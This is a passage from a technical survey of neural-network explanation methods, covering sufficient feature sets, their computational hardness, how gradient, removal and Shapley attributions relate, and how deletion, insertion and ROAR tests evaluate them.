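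On 2,000 ImageNet photographs, they drew a box around the largest highlighted region and counted an error if it overlapped too little with the object. The penalty reduced the error rate from 46% to 43%, but this evidence is weakened because they also used half of the photographs to choose which layers to penalise. In another test, they restored the highlighted pixels to a blurred image, most important first, and averaged the category's score along the way. The penalty raised this average from 0.42 to 0.54.

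People still could not see the changes. Elliott and colleagues attribute this to the first mechanism, which the penalty does not remove. Their maps can therefore show where a small change would alter the prediction, but people cannot tell from the altered image what about the object had to change.

### Sets that are sufficient for the network and meaningless to people

A search can also succeed without adding any pattern and still return something no person can interpret. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) repeatedly removed the word that a gradient estimate ranked as least important, as long as the prediction stayed the same. They also tried removing other low-ranked words to find the shortest input that kept the prediction.

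One model answered the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" from a paragraph about Tesla. When the question was cut to the single word "did", the model still gave the correct answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. The paragraph stayed intact, so "did" was sufficient only together with it. The model may simply have picked the most likely answer in the paragraph.

Feng and colleagues tested three models, each on a different task, and asked crowd workers to do the same tasks with both the original and the reduced texts. The sentence-pair task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and its scores below are only for pairs where it does.

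| Task | Average words left | People's score, original text | People's score, reduced text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a paragraph | 2.3 | 81% | 32% |
| Questions about a picture | 2.3 | 76% | 41% |
| Sentence pairs | 1.5 | 76% | 28% |

When the workers had to choose between a reduced text and an equally short random selection of words from the original, they chose the reduced text only 42% to 62% of the time.

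Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, found the same problem in image classifiers. They repeatedly removed the pixels that the network's confidence depended on least from small CIFAR-10 photographs, until 5% of the pixels remained. Four people tried to name the object in 100 of these images and were right 19.2% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. The table shows the accuracy of one type of network, ResNet20, on the full test set.

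| Test images | Network trained on full images | New network trained on images of the same kind |
|---|---|---|
| Full images | 92.5% | 92.5% |
| Selected 5% of pixels | 92.5% | 92.5% |
| Random 5% of pixels | 10.0% | 50.3% |

On the larger ImageNet photographs, the classifier Inception v3 needed on average only 9% of the pixels to reach 90% confidence. Many of these pixels were near the border of the image. In a photograph of a pizza, they were mostly on the edge of the plate and the table, and in one of a traffic light, they were in the sky.

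### A fault in the method or in the model

One objection to the method is that it tests the network on inputs unlike its training data and then selects those that happen to produce high confidence. The remaining pixels would be enough on their own to produce that confidence, but the network may use different ones when given the whole photograph. Experiments by Hase and colleagues support this objection, since the sets they found preserved confidence much less well in models trained on masked text.

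Feng and colleagues argue that the fault lies in the model, which is too confident when it lacks the information to answer. In one example, a paragraph describes where two football teams practised, and the question is "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" The gradient ranks "Broncos" as the least important word. Without it nobody can tell which team the question is about, but the model's confidence stays at about 0.9, so the low rank is correct.

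They then trained the models further to make uncertain predictions on the reduced texts. Accuracy on ordinary texts hardly changed, and the question about Tesla now reduced to "spend Astor money on ?". Longer remainders are expected after training against short ones, but people's scores on the newly reduced paragraph questions also rose, from 32% to 52%. Training on randomly shortened texts instead did not help.

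Carter and colleagues also blame the model and its training data. A new network trained on only the selected pixels could classify new images reduced in the same way, so they conclude that the pixels carry real statistical patterns. But the selection favours pixels that support the first network's prediction, so the choice of pixels may itself reveal that prediction to the new network. Their comparison of correct and incorrect predictions avoids this problem. Misclassified images had smaller sufficient sets than correctly classified ones, even though the network was less confident about them, which would normally make the sets larger.

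These experiments show that the networks are confident on inputs that should leave them uncertain, but not that they rely on the same few pixels or words in ordinary use. Carter and colleagues also warn that if a network depends on meaningless pixels, a faithful method should show them, and a method that favours sensible-looking regions will hide the fault. This warning applies to every constraint on masks. For example, a smoothness rule that keeps out adversarial patterns could also keep out the scattered border pixels that an auditor needs to see.

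Current language models can also produce output with the same content after much of a prompt is removed, though the remaining text isn't necessarily nonsense. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) shortened prompts that contained worked examples while preserving the content of the output, removing 65.3% of the characters on average and 87.3% for Llama-3.3-70B. These prompts are repetitive by design, so much of the removed text was probably redundant. *Prompt Minimization* (2026) treats prompts that produce the same output as equivalent and suggests that the shorter ones can show which information a model relies on.

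### Many minimal sets for one prediction

Redundancy also means that a prediction can have many minimal sufficient sets. Suppose a model has 20 features and outputs 1 if at least ten of them are present. If all 20 are present, every set of ten is sufficient and no smaller set is, so there are 184,756 minimal sets. As with OR, reporting only one set makes the ten features outside it look irrelevant.

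*Unifying Formal Explanations* proves that the number of sets can grow almost as fast as 2ⁿ for n features. The proof covers sets that preserve predictions with a given probability, averaged over all inputs, but the 20-feature model shows the same growth for a single input.

*Interpreting Undesirable Pixels for Image Classification on Black-Box Models* (2019) repeated the same mask search on one image and got different masks. Carter and colleagues found that two search algorithms selected pixels in different parts of CIFAR-10 images, and that for one network the pixels were concentrated along the bottom edge because of how the algorithm broke ties. Both algorithms checked their sets against the network, so each set was sufficient, but the concentration along the bottom edge reflected the algorithm more than the network.

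The selected sets also differ between networks. Carter and colleagues used one ResNet18 to select 5% of the pixels in each image, and it classified images reduced to those pixels with 94.8% accuracy. A second ResNet18, trained on the same data from a different random start, reached only 25.8% on the same reduced images. The reduced texts of Feng and colleagues transferred better. A different model gave the same answer for 81.3% of 150 reduced sentence pairs, compared with about 33% expected from guessing among the three possible answers.

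A simple check for a redundant cause is to delete the reported set and see whether the output stays the same. In the 20-feature model it does, because the other ten features are still present. But the check can miss partial redundancy. If the output requires a and either b or c, then {a, b} and {a, c} are both minimal. Deleting {a, b} changes the output, so the check doesn't show that c could have replaced b. Finding {a, c} requires rerunning the search with only b excluded.

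### Why the smallest set is hard to find

Suppose a model has 30 yes-or-no features, and we want the smallest set that preserves the prediction for 90% of random fillings of the other features. There are about 30 million sets of ten features. Each leaves 20 features free, with about a million combinations of values, so checking every set of ten exactly would take over 30 trillion model runs. Random sampling can check one set approximately with far fewer runs, but there are still 30 million sets to choose from.

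Macdonald and colleagues prove that this problem is complete for the class NP^PP, which contains searches where even checking a candidate requires a difficult count. Computer scientists assume this class is much harder than NP. Keeping all d features gives a set at most d times as large as the smallest one. Unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee a factor of d^(1−α) for any fixed α between 0 and 1. For 10,000 features and α = 0.1, that factor is about 4,000.

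The proof encodes a logic puzzle in a circuit. The circuit outputs 1 if its first group of inputs encodes a solution to the puzzle, or if every input in a much larger second group is 1. The prediction to explain is the circuit's output when all inputs are 1. If the puzzle has a solution, fixing some of the first group is enough to keep the output at 1 for most values of the remaining inputs. If it has no solution, a sufficient set must contain almost the whole second group. An algorithm that could distinguish whether the smallest sufficient set is small or large could therefore also determine whether the puzzle has a solution.

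Rectifier networks of moderate size can represent such circuits, but nobody trains image classifiers to do so. Gradient descent may therefore find nearly minimal masks for ordinary networks. The theorem rules out only a fast method that guarantees this for every network.

If every removed feature takes a fixed baseline value, checking a set takes only one run of the network. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) proves that finding the smallest sufficient set is still intractable. Its method is to train a network to produce a small sufficient set along with each prediction. This avoids the search afterwards, but only for networks trained this way.

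*Unifying Formal Explanations* identifies a related, tractable problem, which is to find a subset-minimal global sufficient set. Such a set of features preserves predictions with a given average probability over a whole dataset, instead of for one input. A fast algorithm can find one by starting with all the features, repeatedly dropping the one whose removal matters least, and stopping when dropping any other would take the average probability below the given level.

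This works because keeping an extra feature never lowers the average probability. Records with the same values for the kept features form a group, and the average measures how often two random records from the same group get the same prediction. Keeping another feature can only split these groups further, which never makes predictions within them less uniform on average. For a single input, keeping an extra feature can lower the probability, as in the earlier three-feature model, and finding a subset-minimal set is then NP-hard for neural networks.

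However, a global set does not explain why a model rejected a particular applicant. The definition can also give trivial results on detailed data. If every record has a different income, income alone identifies the record and so counts as a sufficient set, even if the model ignores income.

### Dropping one unit at a time: DD-CAM

A weaker guarantee is easier to obtain. In *DD-CAM*, Khadka, Kacker and colleagues (2026) look for a 1-minimal set, which is a sufficient set that becomes insufficient if any single member is removed. They adapt delta debugging, which programmers use to reduce an input that crashes a program to the part that causes the crash.

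DD-CAM searches among units inside an image classifier, such as the feature maps of the last convolutional layer, and removes a unit by setting it to zero. In the paper's example there are eight units, and the prediction requires units 2 and 4:

1. Remove units 1–4. The prediction changes, so put them back.
2. Remove units 5–8. The prediction stays the same, so discard them.
3. Remove units 1 and 2, then units 3 and 4 instead. The prediction changes both times, so put them back and test smaller groups.
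4. Discard unit 1 and then unit 3, because the prediction survives without them. Removing either 2 or 4 changes it, so the search stops.

With M units, the number of tests ranges from about M·log M in good cases to M² in bad ones.

The search does not always find the smallest set. In the earlier model where either a alone or b and c together are sufficient, a search that starts by removing a ends with {b, c} and never finds {a}. Khadka and colleagues acknowledge that their method reports only one 1-minimal set.

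A 1-minimal set, unlike a subset-minimal set, can contain a smaller sufficient set. If a model outputs 1 whenever a and b are equal, removing either feature from the input (1, 1) changes the output, but removing both does not. The search therefore returns {a, b}, although the empty set is sufficient.

DD-CAM tests each unit only once in networks whose last layer adds up the units' contributions. Khadka and colleagues state that this shortcut gives the same guarantee, but it can fail when some units count against the prediction. Suppose three units contribute 3, 3 and −4 to the predicted category's lead over its only rival, for a total of 2. Removing either of the first two makes the total −1, so the search keeps both. It then discards the third, which raises the total to 6. Either of the first two could now be removed without changing the prediction, but the search does not test them again.

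On 1,000 chest X-rays, DD-CAM's maps overlapped more with the regions radiologists had marked (0.26) than the maps of seven related methods did (0.18 for the next best). This is evidence that the maps are useful for finding disease, but not that the sets are small when measured in pixels. A single feature map can respond to many parts of an image, so a few units may depend on most of the image.

### What the search is allowed to change

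A set is sufficient only for a stated range of changes to the other features. Suppose a model outputs 1 if feature a is 1, unless ten background pixels are all black. Another feature, b, always equals a in real data, but the model ignores b. In the input being explained, a and b are both 1 and no background pixel is black.

| Permitted changes to the other features | Minimal sufficient sets |
|---|---|
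| Any values | a with any one background pixel |
| Random values, with 99% of outputs unchanged | a |
| Realistic values, where the background is never all black | a, or b |

The guarantee over all values requires including a background pixel because of a single combination that random filling produces about once in 1,024 tries. An engineer testing a safety system may want to know about that combination, but someone who wants a short explanation may not. For this reason, *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (2025) presents probabilistic guarantees as a way to get smaller sets. With realistic changes, b becomes sufficient because it reveals a, as under conditional replacement.

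The guarantee over all values is also the hardest to check. A single filling that changes the prediction refutes it, so confirming it requires ruling out every such filling. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) proves that the corresponding decision problem is co-NP-complete. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) describes a common compromise, which is to let each feature change only within a limited range. A program called a verifier then tries to prove that no change within that range alters the prediction. The proof doesn't cover changes outside the range, and if the range is narrow enough, even an explanation that fixes no features passes the check.

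Random averages avoid the need for a proof but introduce unrealistic inputs. Heiß, Levie and colleagues (2020) trained a generative model to fill in the removed parts realistically (*In-Distribution Interpretability for Challenging Modalities*). They applied this method to a musical instrument classifier and found that the classifier identified one guitar largely from frequencies between 30 and 60 hertz.

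Their second experiment shows how much it matters how unselected inputs are filled in. A network estimates radio signal strength across a city from transmitter positions, some measurements and a map with missing buildings. In one example, it correctly drew a shadow where a building was missing, and Heiß and colleagues searched for the inputs responsible for it. When they left unselected measurements blank, adding measurements usually raised the estimated signal strength, so the search could identify those that raise it. When they filled the gaps with estimates based only on the selected buildings, the estimated signal started out too strong because fewer buildings blocked it. The search then selected measurements that lower the estimate, including some in the missing building's shadow.

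## When the three families agree and when they must differ

Most methods that score every feature fit a linear model to the network, even if their inventors derived them in another way. The linear model predicts how the network's output responds to a set of input changes, and its weights are the scores. Much of the disagreement between methods comes from using different sets of input changes.

### The scores that best predict output changes

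Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, measure how well scores make such predictions. Let I be a random change subtracted from the input, with one entry per feature, and let φ be the list of scores. Then

infidelity = average of [φ·I − (f(x) − f(x − I))]²

where φ·I multiplies each score by the change in its feature and adds up the results. This is the predicted drop in output, and the term in round brackets is the actual drop. The scores with the lowest infidelity are the least-squares solution:

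φ = (average of I Iᵀ)⁻¹ × (average of I · [f(x) − f(x − I)])

Here I Iᵀ is the table of products of the changes in every pair of features, and the inverse of its average corrects for features that tend to change together. With a single feature, the formula is the average product of I and the drop, divided by the average of I².

If the perturbation I changes one feature at a time by a tiny amount, the formula gives the gradient. If I sets one feature at a time to zero, each score multiplied by the feature's value is the leave-one-out score. If I is always the full difference between the input and the baseline, there is only one drop in the output to predict, so the table has no inverse and any complete set of scores fits perfectly.

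On-off masks give scores between these cases. For AND and OR at (1, 1), suppose the perturbations remove a alone, b alone or both, and removing both has w times the weight of removing either one. The two features then get the same score:

| Weight w on removing both | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 10 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Unlimited | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The first row contains the leave-one-out scores and the last row contains the Shapley values. With more features, computing the Shapley value also requires the KernelSHAP weights for sets of intermediate size. The infinite weight is not a probability, so the formula gives the Shapley value only as a limit.

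Each method therefore has an advantage on its own perturbations. When Yeh and colleagues removed square patches from small CIFAR-10 photographs, the scores fitted to those patches had an infidelity of 2.27, compared with 5.78 for SHAP. When they used SHAP's perturbations instead, SHAP had the lowest infidelity. An infidelity comparison is informative only if the user cares about the input changes used in the test.

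### SmoothGrad and LIME with the same noise

If I is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every feature, the least-squares score for a feature is the covariance between that feature and the output, divided by σ². Stein's lemma shows that this score equals the average slope over the noisy inputs, which is what SmoothGrad computes.

In *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021) use the lemma to connect SmoothGrad with LIME. Their version of LIME, C-LIME, adds Gaussian noise to the features instead of switching them on and off. It weights every noisy copy equally and fits an ordinary linear model to the outputs. They prove that C-LIME and SmoothGrad have the same expected scores if they use the same noise, although C-LIME never computes a gradient.

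The function f(x) = x³ at x = 0 shows the match. Its slope is 3x², so the plain gradient is zero at that point, but the average slope over the noise is 3σ². A least-squares line fitted over the same noise also has slope 3σ², because its slope is the average of x⁴ divided by the average of x², or 3σ⁴/σ².

Agarwal and colleagues state the theorem for any function, but it fails for functions whose output jumps. A decision tree has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so SmoothGrad gives every feature a score of zero, while C-LIME still detects the jumps. Ordinary neural networks are continuous, so the theorem holds for them.

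The match is also only approximate with a finite number of samples. Agarwal and colleagues' bound on the number of samples grows roughly as d·log d for C-LIME but only as log d for SmoothGrad, where d is the number of features. In their experiments, about 100 samples were enough for the two methods to nearly agree, though the networks were small and had at most 15 input features.

The noise width σ can matter more than the choice between these two methods. *SAM* (2020) reports that changing σ from 0.2 to 0.1 or 0.3 altered SmoothGrad's maps considerably, especially for classifiers without adversarial training.

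### Eight methods in one framework

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) extends this approach to eight methods. Each fits a linear model near the input, but they differ in how they change the input and in what the linear model has to match. The baseline is zero for methods that need one.

| Method | Input changes | What the linear model matches |
|---|---|---|
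| Gradient | Gaussian noise of vanishing width | Slopes |
| SmoothGrad | Gaussian noise of fixed width | Slopes |
| C-LIME | Gaussian noise of fixed width | Outputs |
| Gradient times input | Whole input scaled by a factor just below 1 | Slopes |
| Integrated Gradients | Whole input scaled by a random factor from 0 to 1 | Slopes |
| LIME | On-off masks, weighted by closeness to the input | Outputs |
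| KernelSHAP | On-off masks with Shapley weights | Outputs |
| Occlusion | One feature removed at a time | Drop in output |

Layer-wise relevance propagation and DeepLIFT do not fit the framework, because they can give different scores to two networks that compute the same function. Absolute-value saliency maps do not fit either, because they cannot represent a negative weight.

Han and colleagues propose choosing a method that recovers a model's weights when the model is linear. For continuous features, the gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME recover the weights. The other five methods return each weight multiplied by the feature's value, so Han and colleagues recommend against using them on continuous data without modification. This is a weak reason to reject them, because a user who wants to know what each feature contributed needs that product.

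Their second objection to masks is stronger. For f(x) = sin(πx) at x = 1, the output is 0 at both the input and the zero baseline. An on-off mask tests only those two points, so x scores zero, even though the slope at the input is about −3.1.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Han and colleagues also prove that no single explanation of a nonlinear network can be accurate everywhere. The theorem assumes a class of simple models, such as linear ones, and an error measure that is zero throughout a neighbourhood only if the simple model matches the network there. Let D be the smallest worst-case error that any of these models can achieve over all inputs.

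By the theorem, however accurate an explanation is in one neighbourhood, its largest error in some other neighbourhood is at least D. To prove this, Han and colleagues find the input where the explanation is least accurate and use the line from the original input to that point as the second neighbourhood. The explanation's largest error on this line is at least D because no simple model has a worst-case error below D.

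For example, let f(x) = x² for x between 0 and 1. The best line for the whole range is x − 1/8, with a maximum error of 1/8, so D = 1/8. The tangent at x = 1 is very accurate near that point, but at x = 0 it gives −1 instead of 0.

The theorem is weaker than its name suggests. It concerns the largest error, so it applies even to a function that is linear except for one narrow spike, although a linear explanation would predict almost all of that function's outputs correctly. The second neighbourhood can also be far from the input and contain unrealistic data. If the network is linear, D is zero and the theorem rules nothing out. Unlike the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues, it doesn't require complete scores, but it doesn't show that a method fails in the neighbourhood it was designed for.

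Han and colleagues explained 100 predictions of a small network trained on life-expectancy data. They changed the features that each method ranked lowest, which should barely affect the output. When they set those features to zero, LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input did best. When they added Gaussian noise instead, the gradient and SmoothGrad did best. Part of this split comes from multiplying by the input, which would separate the same two groups even on a linear model.

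A user has to assume something about the network to use scores outside the neighbourhood where they were computed. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) argues that common explanations of single predictions give the user no new information about a function that could be arbitrarily complex. They become informative if the user can assume that the function is simple or robust.

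### Noise budgets at small and large tolerances

The noise budgets of Ma and colleagues do not come from a linear fit, but they approach the gradient as the tolerance shrinks. Very close to the input, a smooth function is almost linear, so the earlier result for linear functions applies, with the gradient entry gᵢ in place of the weight:

1/σᵢ ≈ (√d / e) · |gᵢ|

Here σᵢ is the most noise that can be added to feature i within the tolerance e. The factor √d/e is the same for every feature, so 1/σᵢ is proportional to the size of the gradient, |gᵢ|. If the method holds an internal layer steady instead of the output, |gᵢ| becomes the combined rate of change of all the values in that layer with respect to feature i.

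The approximation fails for a feature whose gradient is zero, because it would allow that feature unlimited noise. Unlimited noise is acceptable only for a feature that has no effect on the function. Take f = a + b² at (0, 0), where the gradient is (1, 0). For a tolerance e, the largest noise budget is about 0.82e for a and 0.58√e for b, or 0.008 and 0.058 when e = 0.01. The finite budget for b shows that b matters, even though its gradient score is zero.

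Larger tolerances break the link for other features too. For the saturating function f(x) = 1 − exp(−5x) at x = 1, the gradient increasingly overestimates how much noise x can bear:

| Tolerance | Noise predicted from the gradient | Actual noise limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.030 | 0.029 |
| 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| 0.1 | 3.0 | 0.33 |

The widest-box search of Hara and colleagues does not give ranges inversely proportional to the slopes, even at small tolerances, because it maximizes the sum of the ranges. Suppose the winning category leads by 0.8, the lead has slopes of 4, 2 and 1 with respect to three features, and no feature may move by more than 0.4 in either direction. The search gives the third feature its full 0.4, the second 0.2 and the first nothing. Features with steeper slopes get narrower ranges, as the gradient would suggest, but the widths are not in proportion to 1/4, 1/2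 and 1.

Ikeno and Hara (2018), in *Maximizing Invariant Data Perturbation with Stochastic Optimization*, search for the box without the linear approximation that Hara and colleagues used. They run the network at random points in the box and penalise any point where another category wins. When they turned the lowest-scoring half of the pixels grey in 200 animal photographs, the predicted category almost never changed. The new method consistently did better than the linear version. They suspect the linear version had allowed changes that broke its own limit, but the comparison does not isolate this explanation, because the linear version also limited each change to 0.1 and used one range for each block of pixels.

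### Why sufficient sets do not reduce to weights

Calling a set of features sufficient is a claim about the group as a whole, which a list of weights cannot always express. Suppose an input contains features a, b, c and d, and the model outputs 1 if a and b are both present or if c and d are both present. The minimal sufficient sets are {a, b} and {c, d}, while {a, c} and {b, d} are not sufficient.

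Suppose each feature had a weight and a set was sufficient exactly when its weights totaled at least T. Because {a, b} and {c, d} are both sufficient, the four weights would total at least 2T. But {a, c} and {b, d} are both insufficient, so the same four weights would total less than 2T, which means no such weights exist.

Least squares also averages errors over many input changes, whereas a strict sufficient set must preserve the output without exception. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) likewise separates methods that score each feature from methods that find a subset that can preserve or change the output.

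Sets can still agree with gradients on simple functions. *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis* (2020) looks for a set of at most K features in which a very small adversarial change is enough to alter the prediction. If the function is linear, changing the output by T using only the features in a set S takes a change of length

T / √(sum of gᵢ² over the features in S)

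The best set therefore contains the K features with the largest gradients. When features interact, the best set may include features that have little effect on their own.

### When the rankings agree

The three families rank features in the same order if the function is linear over the whole range tested and the features share a scale and lie at equal distances from the baseline. Linearity rules out interactions, but a function without interactions can still be curved. For methods that remove several features together, the contributions must also have the same sign, because opposite contributions can cancel.

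For example, f = 3a + b at (1, 1) with a baseline of zero meets all these conditions. The gradient, removal scores and Shapley values are all (3, 1). It takes less noise in a than in b to change the output by the same amount, and with a tolerance of 1 the smallest sufficient set is {a}. Each function in the table below breaks one condition. The baseline is zero, and each entry shows the highest-ranked features by absolute score, or the features that an output-sensitivity method selects.

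| Condition that fails | Function and input | Gradient | Leave-one-out | Shapley value | Output-sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal distance from the baseline | 3a + b at (1, 6) | a | b | b | a by noise limit, b by sufficient set at tolerance 4 |
| Linear over the whole range | min(1, a) + b/4 at (2, 2) | b | a | a | b by room to fall at tolerance 0.1, a at 0.5 |
| No interactions | 1.5a + 2bc at (1, 1, 1) | b, c | b, c | a | {b, c} at tolerance 1.5, {a} at 2 |
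| No cancellation | 2a + 3b − 3c at (1, 1, 1) | b, c | b, c | b, c | {a} at tolerance 0.5 |

When features differ only in their distance from the baseline, removal methods give different results from the gradient and noise budgets, which do not depend on the baseline. Changing a feature's unit changes its gradient and noise budget but not the removal scores.

The features also have to lie on the same side of the baseline. In *The Directed Prediction Change*, Iselborn, Dembinsky and colleagues (2025) replaced features with baseline values in order of their scores and measured the change in output. On this test, the gradient did only slightly better than random scores, even for linear models, where it gives the exact weights. They explain that replacing a feature that is below its baseline raises its value, which can raise the output if the feature has a positive weight.

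When the function is curved but has no interactions, the gradient differs from the removal methods. Leave-one-out, the Shapley value and Integrated Gradients still agree exactly, because each feature's contribution doesn't depend on the values of the others. Output-sensitivity methods can agree with either, depending on the tolerance. In the second row of the table, a is in a flat region and can fall by 1.1 at a tolerance of 0.1, while b can fall by only 0.4. At a tolerance of 0.5, a can fall by 1.5 and b by 2, so a becomes the more restricted feature.

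Removal methods can disagree with one another when features interact. In the third row, leave-one-out gives b and c a score of 2 each, because removing either one lowers the output by 2. The Shapley value splits that 2 between them, so a ranks first with 1.5. The gradient agrees with leave-one-out here because the function is linear in each feature separately. A sufficient set shows that b and c work together only if the tolerance is low enough to require both.

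In the last row, b and c cancel, so removing both leaves the output unchanged. The smallest sufficient set contains only a, which has the smallest weight of the three. If b and c varied independently around their current values, their effects would not always cancel.

Real networks sometimes come close to meeting these conditions. Ancona and colleagues found that gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and the other baseline methods they compared gave equivalent results for a very shallow network that classified film reviews, because each word contributed almost independently of the others. Methods usually agree less than this. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

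## Testing the families against one another

When two explanations of a prediction disagree, researchers usually can't tell directly which is right, because they don't know what the network relied on. Instead, they change the input and check whether the output changes as expected from the scores. Most of these tests are circular, because the tester has to choose how to change the input, and methods built around that change have an advantage. In Han and colleagues' life-expectancy experiment, removal methods did best when the test replaced features with zeros, and gradients did best when it added noise. SEAMS, which searches for pixels that preserve the output, scored highest on a test of how well a few pixels preserve it.

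### Deletion and insertion curves

A deletion test removes features one at a time, usually from the highest score down, and records the output after each removal. A good ranking makes the output fall quickly, so a low average output is better. An insertion test starts with every feature removed and restores them in the same order, so a high average output is better.

These two tests can favour different rankings of the same features. For f = 1.5a + 2bc, again at (1, 1, 1) with a baseline of zero, leave-one-out ranks b and c above a, while the Shapley value ranks a first. The table shows the average output over the three steps.

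| Order | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| b, c, a (leave-one-out) | 1.00 | 1.83 |
| a, b, c (Shapley value) | 0.67 | 2.17 |
| b, a, c | 0.50 | 1.67 |

In this example, the best order for deletion is the worst for insertion, because removing b removes the product's entire contribution, but restoring b adds nothing until c is also restored. Leave-one-out predicts the effect of each single removal exactly, yet it has the worst deletion curve because removing c changes nothing once b is gone.

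Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, turn the test into a method. They train a second network, Ra-NEM, to produce maps for an image classifier that stays fixed. Each training step works as follows:

1. Ra-NEM scores the pixels of an image.
2. The procedure picks a number k at random and keeps the k highest-scoring pixels.
3. It fills in the rest with zeros, a blur or noise.
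4. It adjusts Ra-NEM to raise the classifier's probability for the original category.

Because k ranges from one pixel to the whole image, the average over many steps approximates the area under the insertion curve. The table shows the area under the insertion curve minus the area under the deletion curve for 1,000 ImageNet photographs. RISE, a removal method, runs the classifier on many randomly masked copies of each image.

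| Method | ResNet50 | VGG16 | ConvNeXt | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ra-NEM | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| RISE | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| Fixed-area masks | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| Plain gradient | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.33 |

Ra-NEM had the highest score of nine methods on three classifiers but came fifth on VGG16. Møller and colleagues suspect that this is because the trained method predicts a map without testing it on the image. The order of the older methods varied by classifier. For example, RISE beat Integrated Gradients on ResNet50 and VGG16 but lost to it on the other two. Fixed-area masks were at a disadvantage throughout, because they only separate a chosen 10% of the image from the rest, while the curves require a rank for every pixel. Møller and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison may be unfair.

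Ra-NEM's high scores mainly confirm that the training worked. In another test, zeroing an average of 17% of the image in Ra-NEM's order changed ResNet50's prediction, compared with 24% for RISE and 31% for Integrated Gradients, but this is also a removal test. Ra-NEM's maps had almost no correlation (0.05) with its maps for networks with randomised weights. This is better evidence because it means the maps depend on the classifier and do not simply outline the object.

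### The replacement value and the class

Which method performs best can depend on the replacement value. In *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) tested five attribution methods on four time series datasets. They replaced up to half of the time points, once from the highest attribution score down and once from the lowest up, and averaged the difference between the two output curves. The best possible result is 1, and a negative result means that the low-ranked points mattered more.

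For one classifier trained on the Wafer dataset, the same occlusion maps scored 0.28 when the test replaced input values with zeros, 0.06 with local averages and −0.20 with random noise. Occlusion ranked first of the five methods with zeros and last with noise.

The results also differed between classes. On the two-class dataset FordB, occlusion averaged 0.103 with zeros. Baer and colleagues subtracted half the difference between the two class averages, which left 0.015. If both classes supply the same number of samples, this adjusted figure is the average for the worse class, so the other class averaged about 0.19 and provided almost all the evidence in favour of the maps.

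Baer and colleagues suspect that classifiers associate some replacement values with a particular class. If a classifier already assigns a flat signal to class 0, flattening parts of a class 0 signal will not change the prediction, however good the attribution map is.

### Retraining after removal

The output may fall after features are removed because the input has lost information or because it no longer resembles the training data. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tried to separate these causes with a procedure called ROAR (remove and retrain). It replaces the highest-ranked pixels of every training and test image with the average colour, trains a new network on the altered images, and measures that network's accuracy. If the ranking correctly identifies the useful pixels, accuracy should fall sharply.

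ResNet-50 classified 76.7% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels reduced its accuracy to 0.5%, but new networks trained on such images reached 63.5%. Most of the original fall therefore came from unfamiliar inputs rather than lost information.

Under ROAR, plain gradients and Integrated Gradients did worse than a random ranking on all three datasets, at every fraction of pixels removed, although both had seemed to work without retraining. Ordinary SmoothGrad also did worse than random, but a version that squares the noisy gradients before averaging them did far better, for reasons Hooker and colleagues could not fully explain.

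But ROAR, like DiffROAR, measures what a new network can learn from the remaining pixels, not what the original network used. Suppose two features, *a* and *b*, are always equal and the original network uses only *a*. A correct attribution ranks *a* first, but after *a* is removed, a new network can learn from *b* and lose no accuracy. Hooker and colleagues recognise this problem and remove increasing shares of the input, so that accuracy falls once every copy of the information is gone.

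The shape of the replaced pixels may also carry information. If a map traces the outline of a bird, the replaced pixels form the shape of a bird, which a new network can learn to recognise. This might be one reason a map can do worse than random.

ROAR also seems to favour smooth maps. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran it on small CIFAR-10 photographs. When Integrated Gradients or DeepSHAP, a fast approximation of Shapley values, chose which pixels to remove, accuracy did not fall until 70% were gone. Fixed-area masks and Grad-CAM, which both produce smooth maps, did best. The paper's own method did about as well once the researchers smoothed its maps. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also reports a persistent bias related to blurriness. Some of the masks' success may therefore come from their smoothness,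 which their designers imposed to keep out adversarial patterns.

Hooker and colleagues also tried the sufficiency version, in which they kept the highest-ranked pixels and retrained on those. All the methods scored within a narrow range, so this version gives little evidence about which is best.

### Images with parts that cannot matter

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by building a test in which they know which parts of the input can affect each output. In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022) arranged four photographs in a 2 × 2 grid and connected each output to only one of them, so any attribution to the other three is a mistake. The score is the share of positive attribution that falls inside the connected photograph, so a uniform map scores 25%. Two of the photographs show the same category, to catch methods that highlight every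 example of it.

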